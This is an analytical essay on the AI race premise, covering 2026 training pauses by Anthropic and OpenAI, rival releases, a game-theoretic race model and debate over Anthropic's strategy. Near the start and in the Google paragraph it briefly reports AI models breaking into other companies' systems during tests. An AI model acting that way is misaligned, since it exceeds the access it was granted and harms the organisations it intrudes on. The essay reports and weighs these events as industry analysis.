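Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In a post on 31 August, the company said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which models practise tasks for reward.

Anthropic's larger step was to delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. Pretraining was due to start in November 2026 and will now start in January 2027 at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no accident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by then. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical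 staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are following.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. The rule came weeks after the company acknowledged passing its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* points out that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require.

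Rivals kept releasing models during this period. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google had the same kind of warning as the others. In September it disclosed that Gemini had hacked into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

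| Episode | What stopped | For how long | What rivals did meanwhile | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Release of Claude | Summer 2022 to March 2023 | OpenAI released ChatGPT | Probably billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning; the largest planned run | Two weeks; the large run until 28 August | Anthropic paused some training too | Research delays; 20% more computing power for monitored use |
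| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Riskier training environments | Several weeks | OpenAI paused, then released GPT-6 Astra | No figure |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Not stated | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 | "Real competitive cost", no figure |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | OpenAI and Google released new models | "Costly delays", no figure |

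#### What the share price shows

Anthropic is the only company in the table whose shares were trading when it announced a delay. Its shares closed 15.9% higher that day, at $106.45, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Taken alone, this would suggest that investors did not expect the delay to hurt the company.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, gives two good reasons not to read it that way. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. Investors also already knew about the delay, because Anthropic had disclosed in its 26 October prospectus that it would put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". It listed the delay there as a risk and warned that safety measures could slow its progress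 relative to competitors.

#### Why these pauses prove little

In every case rivals carried on with at least some of their work, as the premise predicts. But the 2026 pauses were a poor test because rivals had little chance to pause too. OpenAI announced its two-week August pause only after it had ended, so competitors didn't know about it in time to match it. Companies also plan releases months ahead, so Google's November models would probably have come out on about the same dates whether or not Anthropic was waiting.

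OpenAI and Anthropic also both slowed some of their training that summer, for similar reasons, so neither pause gives a clear comparison with a competitor working at full speed. Both companies kept selling and releasing models. Anthropic released updated versions of Mythos and Fable on 9 November, the month it had planned to start pretraining the next generation. The effect of the six-week delay on that generation won't show until some time in 2027, and even then outsiders won't know how good the model would have been without it.

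Outsiders also can't confirm the delay. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the original and new dates, though its author believes the schedule did change in some way because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

The longer record gives less support to the claim that a slower company falls behind. Anthropic held back Claude in 2022 and kept Mythos from most customers for months in 2026, which Amodei says used up much of its lead. Yet Karpf wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic was winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row. Holding back clearly did not ruin the company. Its lead might have been larger without the delays, or its reputation for caution may have attracted staff and business customers who made up for them.

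A much better test would be for one leading company to announce a pause of about six months in advance and let outsiders verify it. The pause would need to happen when no accident was giving competitors a separate reason to slow down. No company has tried this, and the small form of the premise explains why none would want to.

### How far behind are the rivals?

How much a lab loses by pausing depends on how close its nearest competitor is. WSOC-TV reports that Amodei thinks the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months. By his figures, a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, and could use up half of a three-month lead over another American company.

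These are the estimates of a chief executive who was explaining why his company's delay was a big sacrifice. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if Chinese companies would have to push the frontier forward themselves after reaching it. The premise depends heavily on whether they could, and the current lag is weak evidence of how fast they would advance without a leader. A company six months behind may be able to reach today's frontier because someone else has already shown which methods work, and because it can train on the leader's outputs. If so, its progress would slow once it had nobody to follow.

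The estimates also create a problem for Amodei's own plan. He wrote in his September essay that an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If American companies reached such a level 12 to 24 months later than they otherwise would, and a Chinese company six to 12 months behind kept its speed, the Chinese company would get there at the same time at best and 18 months earlier at worst. To gain the time Amodei wants without losing the lead, the United States would have to slow Chinese companies down as well, and he proposes doing so both by agreement and by restricting their chips.

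### A model of the race

A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), asks when two countries competing to build superintelligence would choose to stop. Its model has four parameters:

- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard
- the size of the winner's advantage
- the cost of losing control of the AI, which can be greater than the value of winning
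- uncertainty about whether the prize exists at all.

Each player weighs the possible cost of a catastrophe against what it expects to gain from the race. Above a certain cost, a player will pause even if its rival keeps racing. Because the two players' thresholds can differ, there are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both players pause |
| Preemption | Both race, even if they think a race will probably end in ruin, because each fears the other's winning more |
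| Trust | Both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears pausing alone |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to close the gap |

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these arise. Two equally strong players value winning at 100 and losing at −100. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if both race, 15% if only one does and zero if neither does. *C* is the harm from a catastrophe.

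- **If the rival pauses:** racing is worth 100 − 0.15*C* and pausing is worth 0, so pausing is better once *C* is above about 667.
- **If the rival races:** racing is worth −0.20*C* and pausing is worth −100 − 0.15*C*, so pausing is better only once *C* is above 2,000.

If both players put *C* below 667, each will race whatever the other does, and if both put it above 2,000, each will pause regardless. In between, each does best by copying the other, so they could both race or both pause. If the frontrunner puts *C* at 2,500 and the laggard puts it at 500, the frontrunner pauses alone. Tripling both the value of winning and the penalty for losing would triple the thresholds to 2,000 and 6,000.

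The claim that others would build it anyway rests mainly on an assumption about the third parameter, the harm from losing control: that rivals think this harm is too small to make them stop, at least compared with what they hope to win. Aditya Sinha, a public policy specialist writing in The New Indian Express, places Amodei's September essay in the Subversion case, because Amodei expects the laggard, China, to keep going and wants export controls to hold it back. In the model, Sinha writes, Subversion ends when the laggard sees a catastrophe as worse than it did before, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have that effect. He complains that Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing accident data with Beijing.

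Sinha also argues that politicians make agreement harder when they describe AI as a winner-take-all contest, because this raises the value of winning. His example is Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins."

The model leaves out a lot, and it has only two players, whereas the real race has at least half a dozen companies in two countries. It is still useful for showing that "the others won't stop" can describe quite different situations. In Preemption, a promise to pause if the other side does would be worthless because each player would break it, but in Trust it could work if each side could check on the other.

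Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause alone in February 2026. In June, Lawfare reports, it said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. If Anthropic meant this, it sees the race as a problem of trust, and its competitors' behaviour depends partly on what they expect it to do.

### Did Anthropic's founders speed up the race?

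Critics of Anthropic argue that its founders did much to create the race they now say nobody can stop. At OpenAI, Amodei helped discover the scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more data and computing power. He also co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. In her book on OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao reports that he wanted to scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the results, to give the company time to make them safe. For GPT-3, he wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually.

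GPT-3 made other companies more interested in large language models, but most executives didn't act on that interest. Hao reports that Google's leaders turned down a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, and changed course only after ChatGPT frightened them. Meta's leaders also declined to invest heavily, and Chinese companies treated large models as one project among several. She concludes that nobody but OpenAI, even in Silicon Valley, put so much money into scaling until ChatGPT showed that people wanted the product.

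Google's hesitation is the best evidence against the large form of the premise. Google had invented the Transformer, the design behind all these models, and had more money and computers than OpenAI, but OpenAI released ChatGPT first. One critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and Google's hesitation makes that plausible.

Amodei replies that the recipe is simple. "Anyone can build it if they have enough money," he told TIME. That is probably true in the long run, since chips were getting cheaper and others could have found the scaling laws. But somebody had to decide to spend the money, and investors spent far more freely once OpenAI had shown that it would pay. In a 2023 interview, Amodei also said that Anthropic hadn't caused the big acceleration of late 2022, and that Google's reaction might have mattered ten times more than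 anything else. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's conduct in 2022, but it doesn't cover what its founders had done at OpenAI.

The order of events also weakens an argument that Altman and colleagues at OpenAI made in 2023, that stopping would be so hard partly because the number of AI builders was rising rapidly. They wrote this six months after the release of ChatGPT, whose success had attracted many of those builders.

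#### The dispute over Claude 3

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable model available to the public. Many people who cared about AI safety were surprised, because they had thought the company meant to stay slightly behind the frontier. That would have let Anthropic study powerful models without pushing competitors to build stronger ones.

People had some grounds for thinking that Anthropic would not push the frontier. In 2023 Amodei said that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building much bigger models than other companies, and that its safety work needed models reasonably close to the state of the art. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, understood that the company had committed not to push the frontier meaningfully. Someone else who discussed the policy with Amodei in October 2022 came away believing that Anthropic would train leading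 models for research but release only second-best ones.

Defenders replied that Anthropic had never made such a promise in public. One employee said he had never got that impression while deciding whether to join. Under the company's written 2023 policy, the only limit on its progress was its ability to keep models safe. Defenders also doubted that Claude 3 advanced the frontier much, because it was only slightly better than the year-old GPT-4 on most tests and worse than a newer version of GPT-4 on some.

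But in a leaked pitch document for potential investors, Anthropic said it believed that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". That is hard to reconcile with staying behind. The two messages could be compatible if, for example, Anthropic planned to lead in private and hold back its best models, or if it had only new entrants in mind. But neither the investors nor the people who heard the message about staying behind would naturally have understood it that way.

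On this evidence, Anthropic didn't break an explicit promise, but it let safety-minded supporters and investors form different expectations and gained from both. By 2026 staying behind was no longer under consideration, and Amodei openly accepted that leading speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz makes the same point more critically, saying that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages others to join both races.

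### The charge of circular logic

In September 2026, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, writing in Mint, accused Anthropic of "some of the most unfalsifiable circular logic to ever come out of Silicon Valley". Anthropic believed AI might kill a great many people, but built it because a less careful company would otherwise build it first. By that reasoning, the columnist wrote, more danger is always a reason to keep going, and "nothing can make it stop".

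The charge is right about the large form of the premise, because whatever happens, Anthropic can say that things would have been worse without it. But it's wrong about the small form, which competitors could refute by matching a pause. The column also complained that Anthropic wasn't slowing down. That became less true two months later, when the company delayed its next model by six weeks. The delay doesn't answer the larger complaint, though, because Amodei still hasn't said what evidence would make Anthropic stop.

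The circularity is causal as well as logical. If each company builds because it expects the others to build, all of them will build, and every prediction will be correct. This doesn't show that the technology was inevitable, because the predictions helped bring it about. Bank runs work the same way. Depositors who expect a run are right to withdraw their money, but the bank might have survived if they had all expected it to.

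Karpf rejects the premise: "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He thinks technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation can change which direction that is. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the race is inevitable, but a weaker one to a single company, which can't change everyone's incentives by itself.

### Slowing down together

Amodei and Altman both say the solution is for the labs to slow down together. Amodei wrote in September that this would give developers time for alignment work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The pressure to slow down came partly from their own staff. More than 1,000 people working in the industry had signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that one of them, the OpenAI researcher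 Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

Coordination between labs faces three serious obstacles. The first is antitrust law, and Lawfare considers a coordinated pause the most acute form of that problem. The second is that governments may refuse to help, as Trump did in September. The third is that China may distrust the effort. Alberto reports that China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as a way to keep China out of AI governance.

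Verification may be the hardest of the three. Amodei used the American and Soviet agreements on nuclear missiles as his model for a limit on how fast AI improves itself. Sinha points out that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks from outside much like one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could help within the United States because they can see what a company is training, but nobody has anything similar in China.

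Altman has been less willing to wait for this to be settled. In August he said the whole field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. In September he said the labs didn't need legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. By late November, OpenAI was complaining that it had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs were working to comparable standards. It published commercially sensitive figures on its own models' progress as a first step towards a shared measure.

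#### Do the calls for a slower pace fit the premise?

A company that believed other labs would carry on if it slowed down would ask for limits on everybody and avoid large sacrifices of its own. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly done this. They continued to release models after calling for a slower pace, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, which cites the Washington Post. When the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay in September, none named a rate of progress they would accept. Sinha observes that such endorsements require no sacrifice.

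In other ways, the calls weaken the premise. Alberto wrote in September 2026 that two American companies dominated progress at the frontier, whereas OpenAI's 2023 claim that stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance assumed a growing number of builders. If only a few companies can build the most advanced models, only those companies need to agree to slow down. Older capabilities keep getting cheaper, though, so these companies could delay dangerous models but probably couldn't prevent them forever.

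The events of 2026 also changed how bad some builders think an accident would be. Altman said the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and within weeks he was talking about pacing development. In the race model, this corresponds to a player raising its estimate of the harm from losing control, which makes a joint pause easier to reach. This one accident changed rivals' attitudes more than years of warnings had, whereas the premise treats those attitudes as fixed.

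Mowshowitz, following a request by Scott Alexander, asked Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it bound every relevant company and country. An answer from Amodei would make the role of the premise much clearer. If he would want the pause, the race is his reason for building. If not, Anthropic would want to build AI even without rivals, because Amodei expects benefits from it and believes it can be done safely.
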